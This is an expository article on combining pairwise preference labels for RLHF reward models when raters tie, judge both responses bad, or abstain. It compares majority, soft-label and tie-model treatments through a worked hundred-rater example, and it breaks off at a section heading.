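# Combining pairwise preference labels when raters are indifferent or abstain

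## Preference labels and the raters who do not choose

Developers of language models use human judgement to teach a model which answers people want, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a person compares two answers to the same question and reports which is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a second model to them, and finally adjust the first model so that its answers score well on the second. Language models now supply some of the comparisons, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

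Several people may read the same pair of answers, and some of them will have no preference or be unable to form one. Whoever builds the dataset still has to decide what to record for the pair, and researchers disagree about what that should be.

### From two responses to a trained model

A comparison begins with a prompt, the text that a user sends to the model. The dataset builder then generates two responses to it, often with different models so that the responses differ. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters wrote the prompts themselves and chose between responses from two variants of the model, producing over a million comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations, generated responses with 17 models, and had three to five people judge each pair. Papers call these people annotators, labellers, evaluators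 or raters.

The judgements on a pair of responses become a label, which is all that the training process receives from the raters. The simplest label marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general notation, a pair of numbers that add up to 1. The label is (1, 0) if the rater prefers the first option, (0, 1) if the rater prefers the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if the rater has no preference. Since either number determines the other, the label can be written as a single number, and it is called a soft label if it can take any value between 0 and 1.

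The labels train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Something has to connect scores to labels, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. Writing r(A) for the score of response A to a given prompt,

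P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these chances. So the scores order the responses to a prompt, but they do not tell anyone whether the better response is actually good.

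To fit the scores, the developer minimises the logistic loss, which for a pair with a clear winner is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. For a soft label μ, the weight on A, the loss has two terms:

loss = −μ log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A).

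Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in experiments where people compared one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The loss on a single pair is lowest when the predicted chance equals the pair's label, μ. A label of 0.5 therefore pulls the two scores together, whereas a pair that the builder leaves out has no effect on them.

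The last step trains the policy, the model that users will actually talk to. The developer looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model before this step, and β sets the price of moving. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales. With a small β, modest differences in score become large differences in behaviour. Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour B. The fitted gap in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and at β = 0.1 the odds that the policy produces B rather than A go up by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, roughly 58. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the same warning in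 general terms: errors of aggregation that look minor in the reward model can grow during this step.

Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trains the policy directly on the same labels, without a separate reward model. It minimises the same logistic loss, but the score of a response is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of that response and the starting model's.

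### Four ways of not choosing

None of this requires a rater to have a preference. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) represents a rater's answer as 1 or −1 for a preference between two responses and 0 for indifference. It notes that human preference datasets seldom allow the 0, since it seems to convey nothing useful about the pair. Another difficulty is that a 0 in a dataset can stand for several different things.

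Sometimes a rater reads and understands both responses and finds neither better. Such a true tie is information about the pair, and if raters report ties sincerely, they should be most common where the responses are close. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and judge the answers, fit this pattern. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% among closely matched pairs of models there, and the rate falls as the margin between the models grows (a correlation of −0.575). In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), 44% of votes between two versions of the same model were ties, against 35% between unrelated models. Christiano and colleagues had ties in their Atari data whenever two clips both earned zero reward. They thought these ties still gave the reward model significant information as long as they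 were not too common.

A rater who answers "both bad" or "both good" may still prefer one of the two answers. Chatbot Arena has four buttons, for A, B, a tie and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model the last of these as a threshold, where the voter rejects both answers if even the better one falls short of some minimum quality. Similarly, someone who would give two essays 3 out of 10 and 1 out of 10 fails both but still ranks one above the other. "Both good" can hide a preference in the same way when even the worse answer is good enough. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, listeners could pick either system, "Both Good" or "Both Bad". There was no plain tie option, so a listener who found two mediocre recordings equal had to call them both good or both bad.

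Chen and colleagues also have evidence that ties and "both are bad" votes behave differently. They tracked 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 between models that did not change over that period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. The share of votes for A or B fell correspondingly, while the share of ties did not change. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes showed no trend. A builder who counted "both are bad" as a tie would therefore see labels drift towards 0.5 over those months, although raters were no less able to tell which model was better. Some analysts probably do count them together. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports a 35% tie rate for unrelated models, well above the 21.1% that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports for closely matched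 ones, and counting both buttons as ties would explain most of the difference.

A rater who cannot follow either of two proofs has no grounds for thinking them equally good, and an honest "can't tell" is mainly information about the rater. Christiano and colleagues distinguished this answer from a tie. Their raters could mark two clips as equally good, which produced a label of 0.5, or say that they were unable to compare them, which kept the pair out of the database. A label of 0.5 trains the reward model to score the clips equally, whereas an excluded pair adds nothing to the loss.

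Other interfaces combine these cases. Meta's raters had to name a winner and then say how much better it was, and the lowest of the four levels read "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* reports that Meta's reward models agreed with the rater's choice on only 52% to 55% of pairs at that level, compared with 65% to 94% of pairs where the rater had called the winner significantly better. Agreement near 50% would be expected whether the responses were nearly equal or the raters were guessing, and the label does not distinguish the two. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an interface that had a button for ties but only one further option to cover both "both bad" and "cannot judge".

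Finally, a rater may never have seen the pair. This is by far the most common case, but it is easy to overlook because it leaves no record. More than 6,400 people worked on the dataset of Wang and colleagues, and at most five of them judged any one pair, so over 99.9% gave no answer because they were never asked. Halpern and colleagues treat such gaps as a basic feature of this kind of data, where a small group of people compares a tiny fraction of the possible responses. A rater abstains, in contrast, when they see the pair but give no judgement on it, either by skipping it or by answering "can't tell". In a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair, an abstention and an unseen pair can both appear as an empty cell.

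A dataset can also contain ties that no rater reported. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They averaged the three scores that agreed most closely and rounded the result to a whole number. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the two responses are recorded as "equal" even though the raters split two to one. Wang and colleagues published these pairs but left them out of reward-model training. Someone who used the dataset without reading how it was made could easily mistake the zeros for indifference.

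### What a forced choice hides

Many developers avoid these distinctions by removing the option not to choose. Lambert describes an eight-point scale from early work on RLHF, running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The scale has no midpoint because it has an even number of points, and the developers reduced each answer to A or B for training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four strengths of preference and no tie option, although the model's developers discarded pairs with similar responses before training.

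Researchers have long disagreed about whether to let raters in pairwise comparison experiments decline to choose. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the "no preference" button controversial. In its simulations, the button made the estimates more precise but biased them toward smaller differences, because some observers pressed it when there was a real difference. The guide recommends against the button for users of its own software, which cannot model ties. That is a sensible statistical reason to force a choice, but the resulting labels still don't record whether the rater actually had a preference.

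When raters must pick A or B, those who find the responses equal, find both useless, or understand neither give the same kind of label as those with a clear preference. Only raters who never saw the pair remain distinguishable, because they cast no vote. Asking for the strength of the preference helps somewhat, since reluctant choices will tend to collect at the weakest level, but genuine slight preferences are recorded there too.

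### One pair and a hundred raters

Suppose 100 raters read the same two responses, A and B, and answer freely.

| Raters | Judgement | Benefit to each from the preferred response | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | slightly prefer B | 1 | 18 for B |
| 12 | strongly prefer A | 5 | 60 for A |
| 50 | indifferent | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | abstain | unknown | not counted |

The benefit is how much better off a rater is with the preferred response than with the other one, on a scale that means the same for every rater. The example assumes that this number exists, but real datasets don't contain it, and ratings of preference strength are only a rough substitute.

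Thirty of the hundred raters are choosers, who name one response as better. B wins among them by 18 to 12, but A gives the greater total benefit, 60 against 18, because A's supporters want it much more. The 20 who abstain could in principle reverse A's lead in total benefit, but they would have to gain more than 2.1 each, on average, from getting B instead of A. That is over twice what B's declared supporters gain.

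If the same people are forced to choose, the 50 indifferent raters and the 20 who abstained must also pick A or B, and their 70 labels outnumber the 30 considered ones. If the 70 split evenly, B wins by 53 to 47, and the population looks closely divided even though half of it is indifferent. If 39 of the 70 pick A, A wins by 51 to 49. A small habit among these raters would be enough to produce that result. Lambert lists several habits that are known to affect preference data, including favoring longer answers, certain formatting, and responses that begin well.

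When raters answer freely, the builder still needs one label for the pair, and proposals for producing it fall into three families. The majority label goes to the response that more raters named, here B. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce their data to majority votes. Weighting keeps a soft label, which might be B's share of the choosers (0.6) or a share that counts every tie as half a vote for each response, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does with one of its datasets. The random-rater label is the judgement of one rater drawn at random, so this pair has an 18% chance of being labelled B, 12% of being labelled A, 50% of being labelled a tie, and 20% of getting no judgement.

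## The case for the majority label

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, report that dataset builders with several judgements on a pair more often keep a single hard label, normally chosen by majority or plurality vote, than a soft one. Convenience explains part of this. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which pools the classifications of eleven language models, uses majority vote because the method is easy to understand and needs no training data or tuning. It also cites earlier studies in which majority vote beat more elaborate statistical models on panels of 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. A majority label also gives the reward model a clear target, since it specifies which response should score higher.

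Two arguments for the majority label are more serious than convenience, which would not persuade anyone who thought the labels were wrong. The first is that majority rule is the only fair way to decide between two options, and the second is that it is the most accurate. Both arguments become more complicated when some raters are indifferent or abstain.

### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, gave the classic argument from fairness. Each voter reports 1 for option A, −1 for option B, or 0 for indifference. A rule turns the list of reports into a group result, which is also 1, −1 or 0, with 0 meaning a tie. May asked for four properties:

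- **Decisiveness:** every possible list of reports leads to exactly one result, and a tie counts as a result.
- **Equality:** the result stays the same if voters swap reports with each other.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter reverses their report, the result reverses too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if A is winning or tied and one voter moves towards A, either from B to indifference or from indifference to A, then A wins.

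Only one rule has all four properties: A wins if more voters name A than B, B wins if more name B, and the result is a tie if the numbers are equal.

Hansen (2009) sets out a short proof in slides with the same title as May's paper. Equality means that only the number of each kind of report can matter. Suppose A and B have equal support and the rule picks A. Neutrality then requires B to win when every report is reversed. But the reversed list has the same number of each kind of report as the original, so A must still win, which is a contradiction. Equal support therefore gives a tie. Positive responsiveness turns that tie into a win as soon as one side gains a supporter, and further supporters cannot undo the win. In Hansen's examples of rules that lack these properties, counting one person's vote twice violates equality, requiring two-thirds for A violates neutrality, and requiring unanimity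 violates positive responsiveness.

The theorem covers indifferent voters, so it is directly relevant here. Under the winning rule, the number of indifferent voters does not affect the result. In the example of the hundred raters, B wins by 18 to 12, and would still do so if the 50 indifferent raters had not taken part.

However, May's theorem only compares rules that return A, B or a tie. This excludes a soft label of 0.6. It also excludes using the judgement of a randomly drawn rater, because the same reports could then produce different labels. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to prefer majority rule over other ways of picking a winner, but not a reason to pick a winner at all. Equality is also open to question, because Bachmann and colleagues point out that people whom an AI system affects to different degrees may deserve different consideration, which equal votes rule out.

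### Four rules called "majority"

When every rater chooses, the response with more votes than its rival is also the choice of more than half of the raters. When some raters are indifferent or abstain, a response may get more votes than its rival without being chosen by more than half. Builders can also add further conditions.

| Rule | When a response gets the label | Result for the hundred raters |
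|---|---|---|
| Majority of choosers | More raters name it than name the other response | B, by 18 to 12 |
| Majority of all raters | More than half of all raters name it | No label, since 51 votes are needed |
| Tie as a third option | It has more votes than the other response and more than "tie" | Tie, with 50 votes |
| Minimum number of choosers | It wins among choosers, and enough raters chose | B if the minimum is 30 or less, otherwise no label |

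May's theorem supports the majority of choosers. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, calls the majority of all raters "weak majority" and notes that its critics dislike how often it produces ties. In the example, B could go from 18 supporters to 50 without getting the label. Leaving the 20 abstainers out of the total reduces the votes needed from 51 to 41, still far more than B's 18. Fishburn's notation uses 0 for both abstention and indifference. Treating the two alike doesn't affect a majority of choosers, but it changes how many votes a response needs for a majority of all raters.

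More strangely, if a tie can win, a response can lose the label because raters moved toward it. Suppose 34 raters prefer B, 33 prefer A and 33 are indifferent, so B gets the label. If two of the raters who preferred A become indifferent, the count is 34 for B, 31 for A and 35 for a tie, and the label changes from B to a tie.

A minimum number of choosers creates a similar problem. If the builder requires 30 choosers, B gets the label in the example, but any one of A's 12 supporters could have prevented this by reporting a tie. Voting theorists call it a no-show paradox when people do better by not taking part, and Bachmann and colleagues propose testing for it in AI systems that take input from many people. Raters rarely know which rule a builder will apply, so deliberate abuse seems unlikely, but an honest vote for A can still give B the label.

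All three alternatives violate positive responsiveness, but that matters less for a dataset than for an election. An election has to fill an office, so it helps if a single vote can break a deadlock, whereas a dataset builder can leave a pair out. Fishburn remarks that if all voters are indifferent, it should not matter to any of them which option wins. The choice can still affect a reward model, because a label on one pair also shifts the scores of other responses that resemble the winner.

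### Accuracy in numbers

The argument from accuracy goes back to Condorcet in 1785. His theorem concerns majority votes between two options, under simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Suppose one response really is better and each rater, judging independently, identifies it 60% of the time. The majority label is then right about 65% of the time with 3 raters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions, provided the number of raters is odd and the two options are equally likely beforehand to be the better one.

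The reason is that each vote for B multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote for A divides them by the same amount. Only the lead matters. B leads by 6 in the example, so the odds are 1.5 to the sixth power, roughly 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. (This assumes that indifferent raters and abstainers give no hint about which response is better.)

On this view a soft label of 0.6 badly understates the evidence for B. But if the raters simply have different tastes, 0.6 correctly describes the raters who chose, and there is no underlying fact that the 92% could refer to. Bachmann and colleagues make the same distinction, arguing that hard labels fit tasks with an underlying truth, while soft labels can preserve legitimate disagreement. A dataset with both arithmetic problems and requests for poems probably contains pairs of each kind.

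Even when one label is correct, the case for the majority label rests on demanding assumptions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence of voters "notoriously violated", and prove under weaker premises that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". If most raters favour longer answers, adding more raters will not remove that bias.

In *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, Meir and Ghalme (2025) identify another hidden assumption, that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote doesn't depend on which option a person prefers. In their model, people vote only if the cost of voting is below what they believe their vote is worth. When only people with almost no cost of voting take part, the less popular option can win almost every time. Paid raters differ from citizens in an election, but uneven participation can reverse their majority too. Suppose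 55 of 100 raters prefer A and 45 prefer B, but only 40% of A's supporters give an answer, against 60% of B's. B wins 27 to 22, and a larger panel with the same response rates would make the wrong result more certain.

### A panel of three

Most pairs never get a hundred raters. Suppose a builder draws three from a large population with the same proportions as the example, so that each rater has an 18% chance of naming B, a 12% chance of naming A and a 70% chance of making no choice. Under a majority of choosers, B wins if one rater names B and the others make no choice, if two or three name B, or if two name B and one names A:

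P(B) = 3(0.18)(0.7²) + 3(0.18²)(0.7) + 0.18³ + 3(0.18²)(0.12) = 0.350.

The same calculation gives A the label 21.6% of the time. The remaining 43.4% of panels produce no label, mostly because nobody chose.

A single chooser decides 44.1% of all panels, which is about 78% of those that produce a label. The panel therefore behaves much like one randomly drawn rater. B gets 61.8% of the labels, compared with 60% if the builder had asked one chooser, so tripling the number of raters adds less than two percentage points. Five raters raise B's share to 63.5%. A very large panel always gives B, but B needs roughly 240 raters to win 95% of the time.

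The builder could require two of the three raters to name the same response. B's share of the labels then rises to 68%, but only 12.5% of panels produce a label. Condorcet's argument depends on having many raters who choose a response, and a panel of ordinary size has too few of them when most raters are indifferent.

### Several raters and several responses

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend majority labels for a different reason. Ordinary training adds each rater's judgement to the loss separately, so the 30 choosers in the example contribute the equivalent of a soft label of 0.6. When a prompt has three or more responses, the fitted scores can then put some other response above one that beats every rival by majority. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by giving each pair a single label:

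loss = −Σ 1[P(i preferred to j) > 1/2] × log σ(r(i) − r(j)).

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of responses, and the bracketed term is 1 if a majority prefers i to j and 0 otherwise. They prove that if every rater ranks all the responses, a response that beats each of the others by majority gets the highest score. (The loss in effect applies the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by their number of majority wins.)

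Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Developers usually pay for only one judgement per comparison, so every label is already 0 or 1, and training recovers the winner if the labels contain one. They call this benefit "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money. The benefit is also modest because the theorem concerns the labels in the dataset. If the builder asks one chooser from the example, that person names A 40% of the time, and training will then favour A, the minority choice.

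The proof for several raters assumes that nobody reports a tie, and a footnote adds that ties "can be resolved arbitrarily". This is harmless when ties are rare, but the example has 50 ties and only 30 choices, so the winner depends on how the ties are resolved. A wins by 62 to 18 if every tie goes to A, and B wins by 68 to 12 if every tie goes to B. If the builder tosses a coin for each tie, B wins about 76% of the time, A wins 16%, and the rest are deadlocks. If the ties are left unresolved, the result depends on whether they count towards the total. If they do, B has 18 of 80 judgements, neither response has more than half, and the pair drops out of the loss. If they don't, B has 60% and gets the label.

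*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much such conventions matter in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so a convention decides about half of the expert "majorities". When splits were resolved by ranking A above B and B above a tie, the expert and crowd labels had opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs. When every split became a tie, that rate fell to 2.5%, largely because far fewer pairs had a winner to reverse. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous and no convention was needed, the rate was 9.2%.

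The choice of treatment had much less effect on averages. Experts and crowdworkers produced the same ranking of six language models under four of the five treatments that Jha compared. A builder who only wants to rank a few models can perhaps use an arbitrary convention. Reward models, however, learn from individual pairs. Jha suspects that they inherit the disagreement but did not train one to test this.

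### When the majority also maximises welfare

The response that most people prefer need not have the higher average utility, because a majority vote ignores how much each person gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a condition under which it does. In their model, each user has a utility for each response, and the aim is to rank responses by average utility. For each pair, one randomly drawn user must pick a response and cannot declare a tie. The model also assumes that two responses almost never have exactly equal average utility.

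Aouad and colleagues prove that if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that more than half of users would pick also has the higher average utility, so there is no need to measure strength of preference.

Ordinary training can miss this ranking even when symmetry holds. Aouad and colleagues show that, for one simple class of models, such training recovers a weighted average of users' preferences, with the most weight on users whose choices are least predictable. People close to indifference, whose forced answers are nearly random, therefore count for more than people with firm views.

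Their alternative, the sign estimator, looks for scores that correctly predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the predicted lead. Because each pair has only one label, the model learns which side most users take from pairs with similar features. A count of correct predictions has no useful gradient for training, so Aouad and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that they make steeper as training goes on.

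The researchers tested the sign estimator on 43,834 pairs of responses and 200 simulated people. Each simulated person was a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey, and it reported a probability of preferring each response. The researchers could therefore compute the true average preferences and compare each method's estimate with them. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true preferences from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs on which they disagreed from 12–13% to 8%. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. However, the test used no human raters, and two simulated people typically gave probabilities only about 10 percentage points apart for the same pair.

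The method fails when the departure is larger. Aouad and colleagues criticise ordinary training with a case in which 70% of users slightly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the other. Ordinary training favours the response that the 70% prefer, even if the minority's loss is enormous. But any majority label does the same, and the sign estimator would too if this were the only pair. The running example is similar, because 12 people care a great deal about A and nobody cares as much about B.

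### The margin and the indifferent

A common objection is that a majority label treats a vote of 16 to 14 exactly like a vote of 30 to 0. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a study of image labels, starts from the observation that disagreement can reflect real uncertainty as well as error. Losing the margin also affects training directly, because a hard label always rewards a larger gap in scores, whereas a soft label of 0.6 limits the gap. A close vote therefore pushes the scores apart as persistently as a unanimous one, and only the other pairs and any limits the developer places on training restrict the gap.

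Defenders can reply that a model has to give some answer, and that matching the vote shares serves people worse. Xiao and colleagues consider a vote of three to two, and suggest that it would be fairer to produce the responses 60% and 40% of the time than to ignore the minority. Suppose the users resemble the choosers in the example and the model can't tell them apart. Always giving B satisfies 60% of them. Giving B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. The majority response therefore satisfies more people on a single prompt, but the argument is weaker over many prompts, where the same group may lose every close vote. Bachmann and colleagues recommend checking for such repeated neglect.

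A separate objection is that the majority label ignores the half of the hundred raters who saw no difference between A and B. Ignoring them is reasonable if the label is only used to choose between A and B, because they lose nothing whichever response wins, so the people who do care should decide. But a reward model also uses the label to learn which features make a response better. A plain "B" teaches it that B's features are worth having, although 50 of the 80 people who gave a judgement thought they made the response no better.

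A builder can keep the majority label and still address this by storing the counts and excluding pairs where too few raters chose a side. Requiring at least two such raters excludes almost no labels when the panel has a hundred raters, but it removes 78% of them when the panel has three raters drawn from the same population.

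## The case for weighted labels and for modelling ties

A dataset builder can record how far the raters lean towards one response instead of naming a winner. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues argue for this in *Beyond the Binary* (2024) because a language model serves millions of people who disagree. In their view, a reward model should predict the fraction of users who would prefer one response to the other. By that standard, the example's label should be 60% for B if the raters who chose a response represent the users.

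But that figure leaves out the 50 indifferent raters, whose answers should presumably move the label towards the middle. How far they should move it depends on how the builder interprets a tie.

### The gap that a soft label asks for

With q as the weight that a label puts on B, and d = r(B) − r(A) as B's lead in score, the soft-label loss becomes

loss(d) = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d).

The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), so the slope of the loss is

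−q(1 − σ(d)) + (1 − q)σ(d) = σ(d) − q.

The loss falls as long as the predicted chance σ(d) is below q and rises once it is above. It therefore has a single minimum at σ(d) = q, which means

d = log(q / (1 − q)).

This is the log-odds of the label, which is 0.405 for the choosers' 0.6. A label of 1 has no finite optimum. (All this holds for one pair on its own. A real reward model fits many pairs with the same parameters, and its gap on any one of them is a compromise.)

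The loss is linear in q, so entering the 30 votes separately gives the same best gap as one label of 0.6. But separate votes give a pair with 30 choosers ten times as much influence on training as a pair with three. One soft label per pair gives both pairs equal influence, even though a share of 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 30 choosers and 28 with three.

Few datasets have enough judgements on each pair to compute the share of raters who prefer each response. Padmakumar and colleagues instead had a language model, Llama 3 70B, produce ten simulated judgements per pair. From these they computed a margin m, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly. They kept the single human label for which response won and trained on −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m). They then asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs, how many users out of ten would choose each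 response. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer.

The test is small, the gain is modest, and the method only partly fits its purpose. As with any hard label, the loss keeps falling as the preferred option's lead grows, so it does not keep the prediction at the share of the population that prefers that option.

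### Half a vote for each response

The simplest way to include ties is to set q = 0.5 for each. Under this half-vote rule, B has 18 + 25 = 43 of 80 votes, or 53.75%, and the gap is 0.150.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) defend the rule theoretically in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Ordinal feedback means answers on an ordered scale, such as "better", "same" and "worse". Their one assumption, which they call the wisdom of the crowd, is that the average label across raters equals the share of the population that prefers the first response.

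If the assumption holds, allowing ties leaves the expected loss unchanged and makes the labels less noisy. Suppose 60% of the population prefers B. If each label must be 0 or 1, it is 1 with probability 0.6, and its variance is 0.24. A label that is 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2 has the same average but a variance of 0.04. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer-grained labels like these never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit pure noise.

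Real raters may not satisfy this assumption. If the 50 indifferent raters would split evenly when pressed, the half-vote rule gives the right share. If they would split 60 to 40, like the choosers, the right share is 60% and the rule understates it. To address this, Liu, Pan and colleagues propose instructions telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. A tie then means that the rater expects the population to split evenly. This should make the labels fit the theory better, but a rater with a strong personal preference could now honestly report a tie, so the dataset would no longer record raters' own preferences.

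Their experiments used a large reward model in place of a population of human raters, with labels drawn from its probabilities on a scale of two, three or five levels. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, five times on each kind of label. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 76.7% with two levels to 80.2% with three for Llama, and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. Because the simulated labels satisfied the assumption by construction, the results confirm that less noise helps but can't show that human ties behave this way.

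A second experiment held the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend at first. For Gemma it was 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% when a quarter of the pairs were ties, and 82.4% when three quarters were. It fell to 49% when every pair was a tie, because a model that gives every response the same score fits such data perfectly. Ties had a larger effect on confidence, and models trained without them were apparently far too confident. Going from no ties to a quarter reduced the loss, measured against the simulated population's true probabilities, from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

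### Models that give ties a probability

The half-vote rule fits ties with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a tie cannot happen. Statisticians extended the model decades ago to allow for ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain the two best-known extensions and the reasoning behind each in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*.

Rao and Kupper (1967) started from perception. Some judges cannot detect a small difference, so they report a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold α. One can picture each rater perceiving the true gap d plus a random error. The rater names B if the result is above α, names A if it is below −α, and otherwise reports a tie. If the errors follow a logistic distribution,

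P(B) = σ(d − α), P(A) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

With ν = exp(α), the same model reads

P(B) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + ν exp(r(A))],

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

The tie parameter ν sets how large a difference must be before raters report it. At ν = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When two responses have equal scores, the chance of a tie is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so at ν = 3 they tie half the time.

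Davidson (1970) wanted to keep a property that Rao and Kupper's model lacks, known as Luce's choice axiom. It requires the ratio of wins for B to wins for A to depend only on the two responses' strengths, whatever the number of ties. He added the condition that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Writing a = exp(r(A)) and b = exp(r(B)), with κ as the tie parameter,

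P(B) = b / (a + b + 2κ√(ab)),

P(tie) = 2κ√(ab) / (a + b + 2κ√(ab)).

Here κ is the odds of a tie between responses with equal scores, so they tie half the time at κ = 1 and never at κ = 0. In both models, ties become rarer as the scores move apart.

### Five gaps from the same raters

The table applies each treatment to the example. The first four rows leave out the 20 raters who abstained. The last column shows how much the odds of producing B rather than A rise when a developer trains the policy with β = 0.1.

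| Treatment | Judgements used | Gap in favour of B | Odds of B multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 18 for B, 12 for A | 0.405 | 58 |
| Davidson | 18 for B, 12 for A, 50 ties | 0.405 | 58 |
| Rao–Kupper | 18 for B, 12 for A, 50 ties | 0.249 | 12 |
| Half-votes | 43 for B, 37 for A | 0.150 | 4.5 |
| Forced choice, all 70 non-choosers toss a coin | 53 for B, 47 for A | 0.120 | 3.3 |

Every treatment favours B, so a builder who only wants a winner can ignore the differences between treatments, but those differences matter a great deal for the trained policy.

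Davidson's model satisfies the choice axiom, so it gives the same gap as dropping the ties. The ratio of 18 to 12 determines the gap, and the 50 ties determine only κ, which is 1.7. In Rao and Kupper's model, the choosers are the people whose perceived difference exceeded a high threshold (ν is 4.4). Far from the centre of a bell-shaped curve, a small shift considerably changes the ratio between the two sides, so a ratio of 18 to 12 among a minority who chose implies a smaller gap than it would if everyone had chosen. The half-vote rule treats each tie as evidence that the responses are equal, which lowers the gap further. A forced choice settled by coin tosses has the same effect on average. Its figure in the table is lower only because it also includes the abstainers, who may have had no view of the pair.

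The disagreement grows with the number of ties. With 1,000 indifferent raters instead of 50, the half-vote gap would shrink to 0.012. Rao and Kupper's gap would fall only to 0.206, close to its limit of half the choosers' log-odds, and Davidson's would stay at 0.405.

In principle, a builder could test which treatment is closest by asking indifferent raters to choose anyway. If the fitted gaps also apply to forced choices, the 50 would split about 30 to 20 in favour of B under Davidson's model and 27 to 23 under Rao and Kupper's. The half-vote rule amounts to a 25 to 25 split. Chance alone moves such a count by three or four votes, so the test would need many pairs.

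These figures also assume that the builder fits the tie parameter to this one pair, but in training one parameter normally serves the whole dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues set ν = 3 and κ = 1, and with those values the gaps in the example would be 0.184 for Rao–Kupper and 0.301 for Davidson. Both models then predict fewer ties than the 50 observed, and fitting the extra ties moves the scores closer together. Ties therefore have no effect on the gap in Davidson's model only when the tie parameter is free to fit them.

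None of the five numbers can be treated as the raters' true preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the more general point that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss.

### Training with ties

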